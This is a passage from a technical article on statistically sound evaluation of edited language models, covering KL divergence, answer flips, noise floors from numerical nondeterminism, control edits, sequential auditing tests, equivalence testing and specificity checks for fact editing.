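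Neither measure shows how an edited model behaves. A model with the same loss as an early checkpoint may make different mistakes from it. Bushnaq and colleagues also read text generated under several kinds of mask, and found most of it qualitatively similar to the original model's. Even with 20 steps of adversarial masking, which produced 0.83 nats in their evaluation, the text wasn't entirely nonsensical. So a model that has "lost" three quarters of its training can still look normal to a casual reader, who could easily miss a loss of rare knowledge.

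### Changed answers at the same accuracy

Accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. An edit makes 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, and replaces one wrong answer with another on 20 more questions. Accuracy is 70% before and after, but the edit has changed 100 answers, or 10%.

Whether those changes matter depends on what the investigator claims. Equal accuracy supports the claim that the edited model does as well on the test, but the 100 changed answers refute the claim that the removed weights had no effect on the model's answers. The investigator should therefore count changed answers, often called flips, and report separately how many of them were originally right.

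Felicio found that flips grow roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, which follows from the rule for leads. A divergence of K can overturn only leads below about √(2K), so if small leads of different sizes are about equally common, the share of answers at risk is proportional to √K. Reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 would then reduce flips by a factor of only about 10.

A count of flips treats all flips alike. When the probabilities of the top two answers change from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the flip may only reflect that the answers were nearly tied before the edit. A change from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90% is a much larger shift. Listing flips by the size of the original lead distinguishes these cases. The count also leaves out answers that came close to changing, which is a reason to report KL divergence as well.

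### Fixed cut-offs, decisions and curves

A fixed cut-off such as 0.01 nats allows a quick comparison of many edits, and if everyone uses the same value, nobody can adjust it to suit their results. But a change of 0.01 nats can be trivial for a single answer that leads by 50 points and serious for one that leads by 2 points, for a 500-token text or for a rare dangerous reply.

A cut-off can also be based on the decision that depends on the output. If each reply costs somebody between zero and B, an edit can't change the average cost by more than B√(KL/2). With a maximum cost of $100, an edit with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats changes the average cost by at most about $7 per reply. This limit is too loose for rare, expensive failures, so it's better to limit the failure rate directly. This approach also requires a known use. A researcher who wants to understand what a subcomponent does may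 have no such decision, and a cut-off that suits one application may be wrong for another.

The third option is to report results over a range of cut-offs. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* ranks edges by their estimated importance, keeps the top k, and reports results for every k. *Skill Path* (2024), which looks for the circuits behind language skills, plots the number of edges and the KL divergence against its threshold. Readers can then apply their own standard and see whether a conclusion holds at other cut-offs.

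The sweep in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* covers losses from about 0.002 to 0.5, or typical probabilities of 99.8% down to 61% for the right answer. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a comparable ordinary model, so the comparison doesn't depend on the choice of 0.15 as the loss threshold, although the size of each circuit does. Conmy and colleagues got a less uniform result when they compared three search methods on a task that involves repeating an earlier phrase. One of the methods, ACDC, had a slight advantage, but only for circuits of more than 20 edges.

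Someone deciding whether to use an edited model still has to choose a cut-off on the curve, and choosing it after seeing the results makes it easy to favour the desired conclusion. Summarising the whole curve in one number, such as the area under it, can give weight to cut-offs that nobody would use.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose building a range of cut-offs into the decomposition. Their current method mostly sorts subcomponents into important and unimportant, although some affect the output a lot and others only a little. They suggest training a function that predicts, for each subcomponent and input, the cut-off at which the subcomponent should drop out of the explanation. An investigator could then choose a short, rough explanation with only the most important subcomponents, or add more until the explanation matched the original output completely. Intermediate causal importances already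 allow this to some extent, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not train them for it.

### Choosing a tolerance before the experiment

The tolerance is the largest change that the investigator decides in advance to treat as unimportant. Suppose a model labels messages to a company as urgent or routine, and staff always follow the more likely label. An investigator wants to show that removing a subcomponent makes no important difference to the labels.

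1. **Start from the decision.** The staff can cope with a different label on one message in 200, so the tolerance is 0.5% of labels. If some errors are worse than others, such as marking an urgent message as routine, those need their own limit.
2. **Measure the original model's leads.** On a set of typical messages, the investigator finds that 0.2% have a lead of less than 0.1.
3. **Convert the tolerance into a divergence.** A lead of 0.1 or more is safe below 0.005 nats. If at most 0.3% of messages reach 0.005 nats, then at most 0.5% of labels can change. This is a limit on individual messages, since an average could hide a few large changes.
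4. **Decide what to do if the edit misses the limit.** The limit is cautious, so an edit that exceeds it may still change very few labels. The investigator should plan to count the changed labels in any case.
5. **Check that the tolerance can distinguish good edits from bad ones.** It has to be above the noise floor, and an edit known to ruin the labels should clearly exceed it. If neither condition holds, the experiment needs better measurements or a different measure.
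6. **Set a separate threshold for claiming an effect.** The investigator might require 5% of labels to change before describing the subcomponent as important for this task. A result of 2% would then support neither claim.
7. **Write down the details.** These include the set of messages, the order of the KL divergence, the positions in the text and whether each limit applies to an average or to single inputs.
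8. **Choose a stricter and a looser tolerance as well.** If 0.1% and 2% lead to the same conclusion as 0.5%, the exact value hardly matters. If they don't, the investigator should report the conclusion together with the tolerance it depends on.

Exploratory work has no decision to base the threshold on, so the investigator can base it on the claim instead. "This subcomponent doesn't affect the model's choice of name" implies a limit on flips between names, while "these 34 edges reproduce the model's output" implies a limit on the total KL divergence. If later results suggest that the threshold was a poor choice, the investigator can change it, but should report the original value and what the conclusion would have been with it.

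## Telling a real change from noise

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 10% of its replies before an edit and 13% afterwards. An investigator can compare this 3-point rise with the tolerance, but two runs of the unedited model might also differ by 3 points. The noise floor is the difference that appears when nothing of interest has changed, and an edit's effect has to be larger than that to count as a real change.

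### Where apparent changes come from

Chat models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so one prompt can produce many replies. Suppose half the prompts never produce the behaviour being measured and the other half produce it 20% of the time, for an overall rate of 10%. If the model answers each of 500 prompts once, the measured rate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is roughly how far it typically falls from the true rate. Ten replies per prompt reduce this to 0.6 points. More replies per prompt can't reduce it below 0.45 points, because the 500 prompts may be unrepresentative.

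When two models are compared on the same prompts, the variation between prompts partly cancels. Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, used the Fisher information to predict the KL divergence caused by quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. For Qwen3-8B, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence ranged from 0.56 on one set of texts to 0.88 on another. But when they used one version of a rounding scheme to predict the divergence of other versions on the same texts, their predictions were within 4%.

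Graders make mistakes too. If a grader flags 90% of the replies that show the behaviour and 5% of those that don't, a true rise of 3 points is measured as about 2.6. An edit can also change the style of the replies in a way that makes the grader less accurate. If wrong flags rise from 5% to 8%, the measured rate goes up by 2.7 points with no change in behaviour. Rerunning the unedited model can't reveal this error, so people should check a sample of replies without knowing which model wrote them.

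Even a model that always picks the most likely word can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 80 different texts when it answered the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

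*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) links such differences to the order in which parallel threads run. Thinking Machines found that repeating the same matrix multiplication gives identical results, and attributes the differences instead to batch size, the number of users' requests a server processes together. Batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. With software that fixes this order, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, fixing the order increased the time from 26 seconds to 42.

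The size of the problem depends heavily on the number format. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 keeps fewer significant digits. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps many more than either. Yuan and colleagues ran each model in 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) counted how often a small Qwen model's most likely word changed when the model processed texts in batches of 32 instead of one at a time. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of running the same weights, one of which reuses stored results from earlier words.

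| Number format | Standard deviation of accuracy, 30 competition problems (Yuan and colleagues) | Same model, MATH500 | Most likely word changed (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) | KL between two runs, nats (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 0.98% | 0.0011 |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 0.14% | 0.000018 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0.12 points | 0 | 0.00000000008 |

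The accuracy figures are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning. The 9-point spread is partly due to the small test, in which each of the 30 answers is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, numerical noise affected accuracy much less, even though it made over 90% of the solutions diverge at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

Calculating KL divergence in code can introduce rounding errors. When two outputs are nearly the same, the formula adds positive and negative terms that almost cancel. In the earlier example where an edit moved one percentage point of probability, the terms were about 0.0101 and −0.0098, and the total was 0.0003. For smaller edits, rounding errors can exceed the total and even make it negative. Yang and colleagues checked the scores that a standard library calculated in FP32 for connections in GPT-2 models. In three experiments,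 19%, 46% and 59% of the scores were negative or wrong by more than 10%. The errors were mostly in scores below about 0.000001 nats, so they hardly affected the ranking of the most important connections, but they could change which minor ones passed a threshold. Replacing negative values with zero hides the errors. The researchers' code avoids them by working directly from the logits and adding only terms that can't be negative.

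### Measuring the noise floor

To measure the noise floor, an investigator compares the unedited model with itself.

1. **Repeat the run exactly.** If the model always picks the most likely word, the two outputs should be identical. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty call this an identity control, and it showed no changed words in any of their valid runs. If the outputs differ, something in the set-up is varying unnoticed.
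2. **Change what will differ in the real experiment.** If the edited model will run on another GPU or with another batch size, the unedited model should too. *Factorized Context Attention* makes this comparison on a test with 225 questions.
3. **Apply an edit of size zero.** Loading, converting and saving the weights can alter them even when δ is 0.
4. **Repeat sampled replies with new random seeds.** If the edit's effect is larger than the difference in each of 99 comparisons of the unedited model with itself, the chance of this happening without a real effect is about 1%.

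*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) found that raising the batch size from 1 to 8 changed five or six answers, depending on how the model gave them. Some went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the score moved by at most three questions. The paper therefore treats differences of up to three questions as noise.

A noise floor applies only to the conditions under which the investigator measured it. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's BF16 tests with 384-token texts, batching changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of positions when the batch size was 16, but had no effect when it was 32. With 512-token texts, batching had no effect at any of the three batch sizes tested, so someone who checked only that length would conclude that there was no noise.

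Lu and Ni found that changing the order of additions in Qwen3-8B produced a divergence of 0.17 to 0.22 nats over 768 tokens, or about 0.0002 to 0.0003 nats per token. This noise floor is far below a tolerance of 0.01 nats per token. But it is about ten times the limit of 0.00002 nats per token that would keep the total for 500 tokens at 0.01, so you can't verify that limit by comparing runs from different set-ups. Reruns that used the same low-level routines were identical bit for bit, so using the same routines for every run removes the problem.

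Rounding can also erase the edit. In BF16, weights near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. If an edit adds 0.00005 to a weight stored in BF16, the computer rounds the result back to the original value. The investigator should check how much of the edit is left after saving, or keep the weights in FP32.

With every setting fixed, repeated runs of the same model produce identical text, but a difference after an edit may still mean very little. Almost any edit slightly changes the intermediate values and can alter which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, after which the texts diverge. Comparing the edit with edits in other directions shows whether the chosen direction had any effect beyond this.

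### Control edits

Researchers can use three kinds of control edit to answer different questions. The table illustrates them with invented figures for an edit that makes a model refuse more requests.

| What the investigator changes | KL from original (nats) | Rise in refusals | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen direction | 0.050 | 20 points | |
| Random directions of the same length | 0.002 | 0 points | Would any edit of this length do the same? |
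| Random directions with the same KL | 0.050 | 1 point | Would any edit that disturbs the output this much do the same? |
| Unrelated trained components, same KL | 0.050 | 15 points | Would changing any working part of the network do the same? |

In the last control, most of the effect also appears when the investigator disturbs parts with no known connection to refusing, so the direction seems less specific than it looks from the first control alone. Perhaps this model tends to refuse whenever something disrupts its normal processing.

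Comparing an edit with a random change of the same length is easy, and it was enough for Ilharco and colleagues to show that their task vectors did more than random noise. But such a random change usually disturbs the output much less than an edit does, so beating it is a weak test. In an extreme case, Lu and Ni rounded one weight matrix of Qwen3-32B to four bits and scaled the rounding errors to a quarter of their full size. These errors produced about 33 times the KL divergence expected if their signs had been unrelated to the gradient. Rounding the matrix's weights up or down at random removed this excess.

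To match the KL divergence, the investigator can use the quadratic law to choose a first step for a random direction u:

δᵤ = δᵥ √(vᵀFv / uᵀFu).

If the chosen direction v has 3.6 times the Fisher information of the random direction u, the random step has to be 1.9 times as long to produce the same divergence. The investigator then measures the actual divergence and adjusts the step, since the law may fail at that distance. The two edits should have equal divergence on the same prompts, and preferably change the same layers with the same rank. Otherwise the test compares a rank-one edit to one matrix with a random change spread across the whole network.

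Unrelated components are a useful third control because training has shaped them, unlike random directions. They should come from the same layer as the chosen component and be about as active. Kasliwal and colleagues' lowest-ranked channels come close to this control, and on Gemma, editing them raised refusals almost as much as editing the highest-ranked ones. One control edit is not enough, because it might be unusual. If k of N control edits have at least as large an effect as the chosen edit, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). Reaching 5% therefore takes at least 19 controls, even when k is 0.

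### A test with a tolerance built in

Investigators often don't know how many prompts they will need. If they run an ordinary test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stop at the first significant result, they will find an effect about 19% of the time when none exists. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that allows repeated checks and ignores changes smaller than a tolerance. It is meant for companies and regulators checking whether an update has changed a model, but it can also compare a model before and after a weight edit.

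1. **Score the behaviour.** Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring function gives each reply a number between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. Call the original model's score b and the edited model's score b′.
2. **Define a distance between the distributions of scores.** A small neural network φ turns each score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than ½. The distance is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any such network can achieve.
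3. **Set the tolerance ε.** The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the distance is at most ε.
4. **Place a bet.** For each prompt, the betting score is S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε). The network has trained only on earlier prompts, so it can't adapt its bet to the answer.
5. **Update the wealth.** The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by each betting score. The test reports a change if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

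If the true distance is within the tolerance, the average of 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε never exceeds exp(ε), the wealth does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The investigator can therefore check the wealth after every prompt and stop at any time.

Suppose a reply scores 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and φ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A tolerance of 5 percentage points corresponds to an ε of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The largest possible bet multiplies the wealth by 1.188 if only the edited model shows the behaviour, by 0.792 if only the original does, and by 0.990 otherwise. The table assumes that the original model shows the behaviour in 10% of replies and that the two models' replies are independent.

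| Rate after the edit | Average change in ln(wealth) per prompt | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | −0.0081 | Wealth shrinks, no alarm |
| 16% | −0.0025 | Wealth shrinks, no alarm |
| 20% | +0.0050 | Alarm after about 600 prompts |

The test correctly does not flag the rise to 13%, but it will usually also miss the rise to 16%, which exceeds the tolerance by one point. Limiting φ to ±0.02 would fix this but require about 14,000 prompts. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects every change beyond the tolerance, but their proof assumes that the bets make the wealth grow fast enough. With the wider limits in this example, no available bet does so at 16%. A failure to detect a change therefore does not prove that the change is within the tolerance.

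Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero and tried to detect fine-tuning that had removed the safety training from Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models. They made ten altered versions of each and scored the toxicity of the replies. Even for the Llama versions closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs with up to 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

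They then trained Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, which made it more toxic. They set a strict tolerance of 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. With 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five changes every time. It detected them less often as the tolerance was raised towards each model's true distance. For one model, the test raised 3 false alarms in 24 runs at two tolerance settings, more than the expected 5%, though this could be due to chance or an error in the estimated distance.

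In a translation experiment, ε was 0.0072, the estimated change from adding worked examples to Llama 3's prompts. Another model, Aya-23-8B, translated much better than Llama 3, and the test nearly always detected the difference within 100 prompts. All these results depend on a good way to score the behaviour. The test isn't designed for changes confined to rare prompts, such as those containing a hidden trigger, because ordinary prompts may never reveal them.

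Three later papers, all from 2026, also use betting. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* uses a bet against the largest tolerated shift, rather than against no shift, and in favor of a shift large enough to require action. It proves that this bet controls false alarms for every tolerated shift if the data are normally distributed with unchanged variance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* uses betting to test a model on subgroups the auditor selects during the audit. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, which cites Richter and colleagues, applies betting to data streams.

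Other researchers test whether two models are identical, often to find out whether a company has changed the model behind its service. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares samples of text to identify which model a service is running. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the distributions of linguistic features in the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) averages the log-probability of each possible first word over repeated requests, measures the distance between the two models' averages, and checks how often randomly reassigning the requests between the models gives a larger distance. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) compares which words are tied for most likely, using the lowest temperature. If one model produces a word that the other never does, their sets of tied words differ.

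These tests are less useful to someone who has just edited the weights and already knows that the models differ. With enough data, a test of exact equality will detect almost any edit that affects the output, so the size of the change matters more.

### Detecting a difference and showing equivalence

A test that finds no difference doesn't show that two models are equivalent, because a small enough experiment will miss almost any difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that compression hardly affects a model. An investigator can support such a claim with two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise as large as a chosen tolerance and the other to rule out a fall as large. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the tolerance in both directions.

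How to interpret the rise from 10% to 13% depends on the number of prompts. The table assumes a tolerance of 5 points and separate prompts for each model.

| Prompts per model | 95% interval for the rise | 90% interval | Is there a real rise? | Is it within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −1.0 to 7.0 | −0.3 to 6.3 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 0.2 to 5.8 | 0.7 to 5.3 | Yes | Not shown |
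| 5,000 | 1.75 to 4.25 | 1.95 to 4.05 | Yes | Yes |

With 500 prompts, the investigator can't claim either a change or equivalence, but with 5,000 they can conclude that the change is real and small enough to tolerate. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports a similar result. Four models' scores differed between the two languages by up to 4.8 points, which was statistically significant but well within the benchmark's 10-point margin.

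Using the same prompts for both models can make the experiment much more precise. Suppose 20 of 500 prompts gain the behaviour after the edit and 5 lose it. The rise is still 3 percentage points, but the 95% interval is now 1.1 to 4.9. If 60 prompts gain it and 45 lose it, the rise is the same but the interval is −1.0 to 7.0, no better than with separate prompts. Using the same prompts helps when the edit leaves most replies unchanged, and sampling replies at random reduces the benefit.

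A paper can also report the tightest tolerance that its data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this because its more than 11,000 paired trials are enough to detect effects far too small to matter. In the example, the tightest tolerance is 6.3 points with 500 prompts per model and 4.05 with 5,000. Readers can compare these numbers with the tolerance that suits their purpose, whereas testing against a tolerance fixed in advance, such as the 5-point bound in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), gives a yes-or-no answer.

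An equivalence test also needs a control that should fail it. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared five ways of routing text through a network, and all ten pairs counted as equivalent at a margin of 0.03 in loss. The control was another router, whose loss was 0.033 lower than the best of the five, with a 90% interval of 0.025 to 0.041. It fails the test at 0.03 but would pass at 0.05, the paper's widest margin, so passing at 0.05 is weak evidence that two routers perform equally well.

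KL divergence can't be negative, so showing equivalence requires only an upper confidence limit below the tolerance. To estimate that limit, the investigator should resample whole texts instead of single words, because words in the same text are not independent. A few texts can also dominate the average, and a small sample may miss them.

### Trying thousands of components

If an investigator tests 10,000 components that have no effect, about 500 of them will pass a test at the 5% level. Suppose the investigator runs a separate comparison for each component, using 500 fresh prompts per model, and the behaviour's true rate is always 10%. The component with the largest apparent effect will typically seem to raise that rate by about 7 percentage points.

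The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 10,000 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.000005. The rise from 10% to 13% with 5,000 prompts per model has a p-value of about 0.0000026, so it passes. With 500 prompts per model the p-value is 0.14, which fails even without a correction. Holm's method, which *NOLLI* uses for its equivalence tests, is slightly less strict. It divides the threshold by the number of tests for the smallest p-value, by one fewer for the next smallest, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

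Both methods limit the chance of even one false discovery, but someone drawing up a list for further study may accept a few. If 200 of 10,000 components have p-values below 0.001, we would expect about 10 by chance, so roughly 5% of the list is probably wrong. Researchers who control this share, called the false discovery rate, miss fewer real effects than they would with either method.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) recommends a separate betting process for each hypothesis when an experiment continues until the evidence is clear, because ordinary p-values are not valid under that stopping rule. With a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 components, the wealth in each process would have to reach 200,000 instead of 20 for a result to count as significant. This takes only about four times as many prompts because wealth grows by multiplication.

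The count of tests should include every combination of step size, sign and measure that the investigator tried. Testing a single component at ten step sizes, with both signs and five measures, gives 100 chances to find an effect.

The effect selected as the best is likely to be overestimated, even after the p-values are corrected. Lu and Ni saw this when they used predicted KL divergence to decide which layers to round more coarsely. With eight texts, they tended to choose layers that happened to look harmless on those texts, and the measured divergence was 1.20 to 1.41 times the prediction. With 256 texts, the ratio fell to 1.06 to 1.08, and they estimated by resampling that selection accounted for only about 2 percentage points of that excess. An investigator can avoid this bias by screening all the components on one set of prompts, then measuring the best few again on different prompts.

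## Checking that only the intended behaviour changed

An edit with a large, real effect is still a bad edit if it also changes outputs it should have left alone. To check for this, an investigator needs two sets of inputs. The behaviour should change on the on-target inputs, where the investigator measures how far the output moves towards the reference. Nothing should change on the off-target inputs, so the reference there is the original output, and any divergence from it above the noise floor is an off-target effect.

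The investigator should define both sets by the behaviour, before seeing which inputs the edit affects. Suppose an edit is meant to change how a model completes every emoticon, but it works only on those that begin with ":" and fails on those that begin with "=". If the on-target set contains only inputs that activate the edited weights, it excludes the failures and the edit looks perfect. NPEFF's KL ratio has the same limitation, because a factor's own coefficients determine its top inputs.

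### Near the target and across the data

Side effects are most likely on inputs that resemble the target, since these partly activate the same weights. In the earlier fact-editing example, an edit to Paris affected Marseille 80% as much as it affected Paris. But testing similar inputs finds only the side effects that somebody thought to look for. A random sample of the whole data distribution can reveal others, though averaging over it dilutes any effect on a small group. The investigator therefore needs both kinds of input.

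### The emoticon edit

Bushnaq and colleagues used both kinds to test the edit that made their model predict shocked faces. Characters such as ":" and "=" often appear outside emoticons, so they couldn't simply make "o" more likely after every colon. They found six subcomponents in the second feedforward matrix of layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon, but weakly or not at all to the same character elsewhere, and edited one of them.

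Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponent's read direction a and replaced its write direction b with

b′ = −αû,

where û is the direction that raises the logit of "o", scaled to length one, and α sets the strength. The edited matrix is W′ = W − (b + αû)aᵀ. The minus sign is there because a·h, which multiplies the write direction, is negative on emoticons for this subcomponent. If a·h is −2 and α is 3, for example, the layer adds 6û, and "o" becomes more likely.

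The on-target measure was the average probability of "o" at the positions where the subcomponent was active. There were two off-target measures, both KL divergences from the original model:

- **Surrounding:** the divergence on the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after each token for which the subcomponent was causally important, in 50 held-out examples.
- **Global:** the divergence on all tokens for which it was not causally important, in samples from the whole dataset.

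The surrounding measure combines two kinds of side effect. The model processes text from left to right, so its predictions before an emoticon can't depend on the emoticon. Any change in those predictions means the subcomponent responds to the earlier tokens. Predictions after the emoticon can also change because attention in layer 3 carries the edited activations forward. Reporting changes before and after the emoticon separately would distinguish these causes.

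For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them. Each training example contained one emoticon token and the 20 tokens on either side. The training objective rewarded predicting "o" after the emoticon token and penalised changes to the other predictions.

| Adapter compared with the manual edit | Surrounding tokens | All other text |
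|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on 10 examples | Better | Worse |
| LoRA trained on 947 examples | Better | Better |

Ten examples contain only about 400 surrounding tokens, compared with about 38,000 in 947 examples. Four hundred was probably too few to keep the adapter from changing predictions in unrelated text. Measuring only the surrounding tokens would have made the 10-example adapter look better than the manual edit and hidden the adapter's wider side effects.

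Goodfire says the manual edit's off-target effects are similarly low to those of fine-tuning, but acknowledges a gap in performance. Bushnaq and colleagues call the experiment very preliminary and the task cherry-picked, because they chose it after noticing that the model had a few subcomponents used only for emoticons. But they used the first editing technique they tried. Some of the side effects may come from the layer between the edit and the output, so a write direction that avoids disturbing that layer might do better. They think manual edits are promising where correctly labelled data are hard to get, or where people want to understand what the edit does.

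All three measures also have a weakness, which is that they depend on the activity or causal importance of the edited subcomponent. If an emoticon activates only the other five subcomponents, the global measure treats its token as off-target, so a failure to predict "o" there counts as a success. To show that the model predicts shocked faces for all emoticons, the investigator would need a list of emoticons collected without reference to the edited subcomponent.

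### Fine-tuning by rescaling subcomponents

In 2026, a researcher used the same model and decomposition for an exploratory case study in fine-tuning. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German text while preserving its ability to predict English. Training adjusted only the multipliers on selected subcomponents and added no new weights. Each multiplier starts at 1, and training can raise it, lower it or make it negative, which reverses the subcomponent's contribution.

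The first attempt used 16 subcomponents that seemed related to German. Most of their automatically generated labels referred to foreign text in general, and only one mentioned German alone. The researcher then trained a single number, the multiplier on that subcomponent. This raised the loss on German to about 10.83 nats, the level of uniform guessing, while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1. The training used about four tokens of German text, compared with 32 for LoRA adapters. This comparison favours the single multiplier because producing the decomposition and its labels had already used a lot of German text.

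The researcher had meant to protect everything except German, but the training penalty mistakenly covered only English, which made the side effects more informative. Both the LoRA adapters and the 16 multipliers often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian. The best single-multiplier solution left French and Spanish almost untouched but damaged Italian. The researcher checked which texts activated the subcomponent and found that it was not purely German, so its label was wrong. Researchers can use a label to choose which off-target inputs to test, but they still need to run the tests.

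All three methods preserved the model's performance on code, although the training data contained none. Some adapters preserved performance on the parliamentary English they had trained on but badly damaged it on English from other sources. An off-target test should therefore include text from sources that the training penalty didn't cover. Adapters restricted to the matrix that contains the German subcomponent also damaged performance on the other languages, so editing the right matrix wasn't enough to limit the change to German. The study covers one small model and one target language, and it doesn't compare the subcomponent with a direction found by another interpretability method.

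### Specificity tests for edited facts

Research on fact editing has standard tests for off-target changes, usually called specificity or locality tests. CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues published with ROME, contains 21,919 false statements to write into a model. One changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Each statement comes with neighbourhood prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". The score is the share of these prompts for which the edited model gives the right answer a higher probability than the inserted one.

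Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found that this test misses large side effects because its prompts never mention the edited subject and its score considers only two possible answers. In one example, they edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and the logits of related words such as "Vatican" rose.

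Their harder test, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. They also measured the KL divergence from the original model over all possible next words. The table gives results for GPT-J. MEMIT extends ROME by spreading an edit over several layers.

| Model | Score on CounterFact | Score on CounterFact+ | KL on CounterFact+ relative to CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
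| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | |
| Fine-tuning of one layer, with limited weight changes | 0.79 | 0.54 | 1.6 times |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 5.1 times |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 11 times |

The unedited model is an essential control here. Its own score falls by 0.20, so the extra sentence confuses even a model that nobody has edited. The damage from ROME is the remaining gap, which is 0.30 on CounterFact+ and only 0.04 on CounterFact. (The published KL values are around 0.00001, which is implausibly small for edits that change so many answers. The calculation may have averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing, in which case the ratios would still hold.)

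The ranking of the methods also changes, from MEMIT scoring best on CounterFact to fine-tuning scoring best on CounterFact+. But fine-tuning works less well on prompts that reword the edited fact, so some of its apparent specificity may come from making a weaker edit.

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) found similar failures when the edited subject appeared in the context. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model wrongly gave the inserted answer in more than half of the test cases. On questions about other properties of the edited subject, the inserted answer had an average probability of 48.4%, compared with 3.3% for the right answer. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still measures specificity by comparing the probabilities of two answers on neighbourhood prompts, which doesn't measure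 changes in the rest of the output.

### Repeated edits and general ability

A model that passes these tests after one edit may fail after thousands. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, wrote 10,000 facts into language models one at a time. After about 2,000 edits with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct stopped giving the inserted answers and became much less accurate at judging the sentiment of film reviews.

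Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the way weight changes accumulate. If a method calculates each edit without accounting for earlier ones, as MEMIT does, the magnitude of the weight matrix can grow in proportion to the number of edits. Methods that also protect earlier edits, such as AlphaEdit, can limit this to logarithmic growth. Liu and colleagues' method calculates a single change to the original weights that fits all the edits so far, so the magnitude of that change has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of edits. These worst-case limits assume that the individual edits stay bounded.

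The table shows results for their method on Qwen3-8B, in percent.

| Edits | Edit succeeded | Succeeded on rephrased prompts | Kept original answer on unrelated prompts | General knowledge (MMLU) | Film reviews (SST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 83.0 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 81.5 |

General ability barely changed, but the score of 11.3% on unrelated prompts is hard to interpret. If "original answer" means the unedited model's own most likely word, that model would score 100%, and 11.3% would mean that editing changed most of its answers. If it means the correct answer in the dataset, the unedited model might also score quite low. We can't tell which is meant, because the published figures start at 1,000 edits and leave out the unedited model. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, the score on unrelated prompts fell by about a fifth of its value,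 while the general knowledge score fell by less than 3%. Good results on general tests are therefore weak evidence that unrelated facts are intact.

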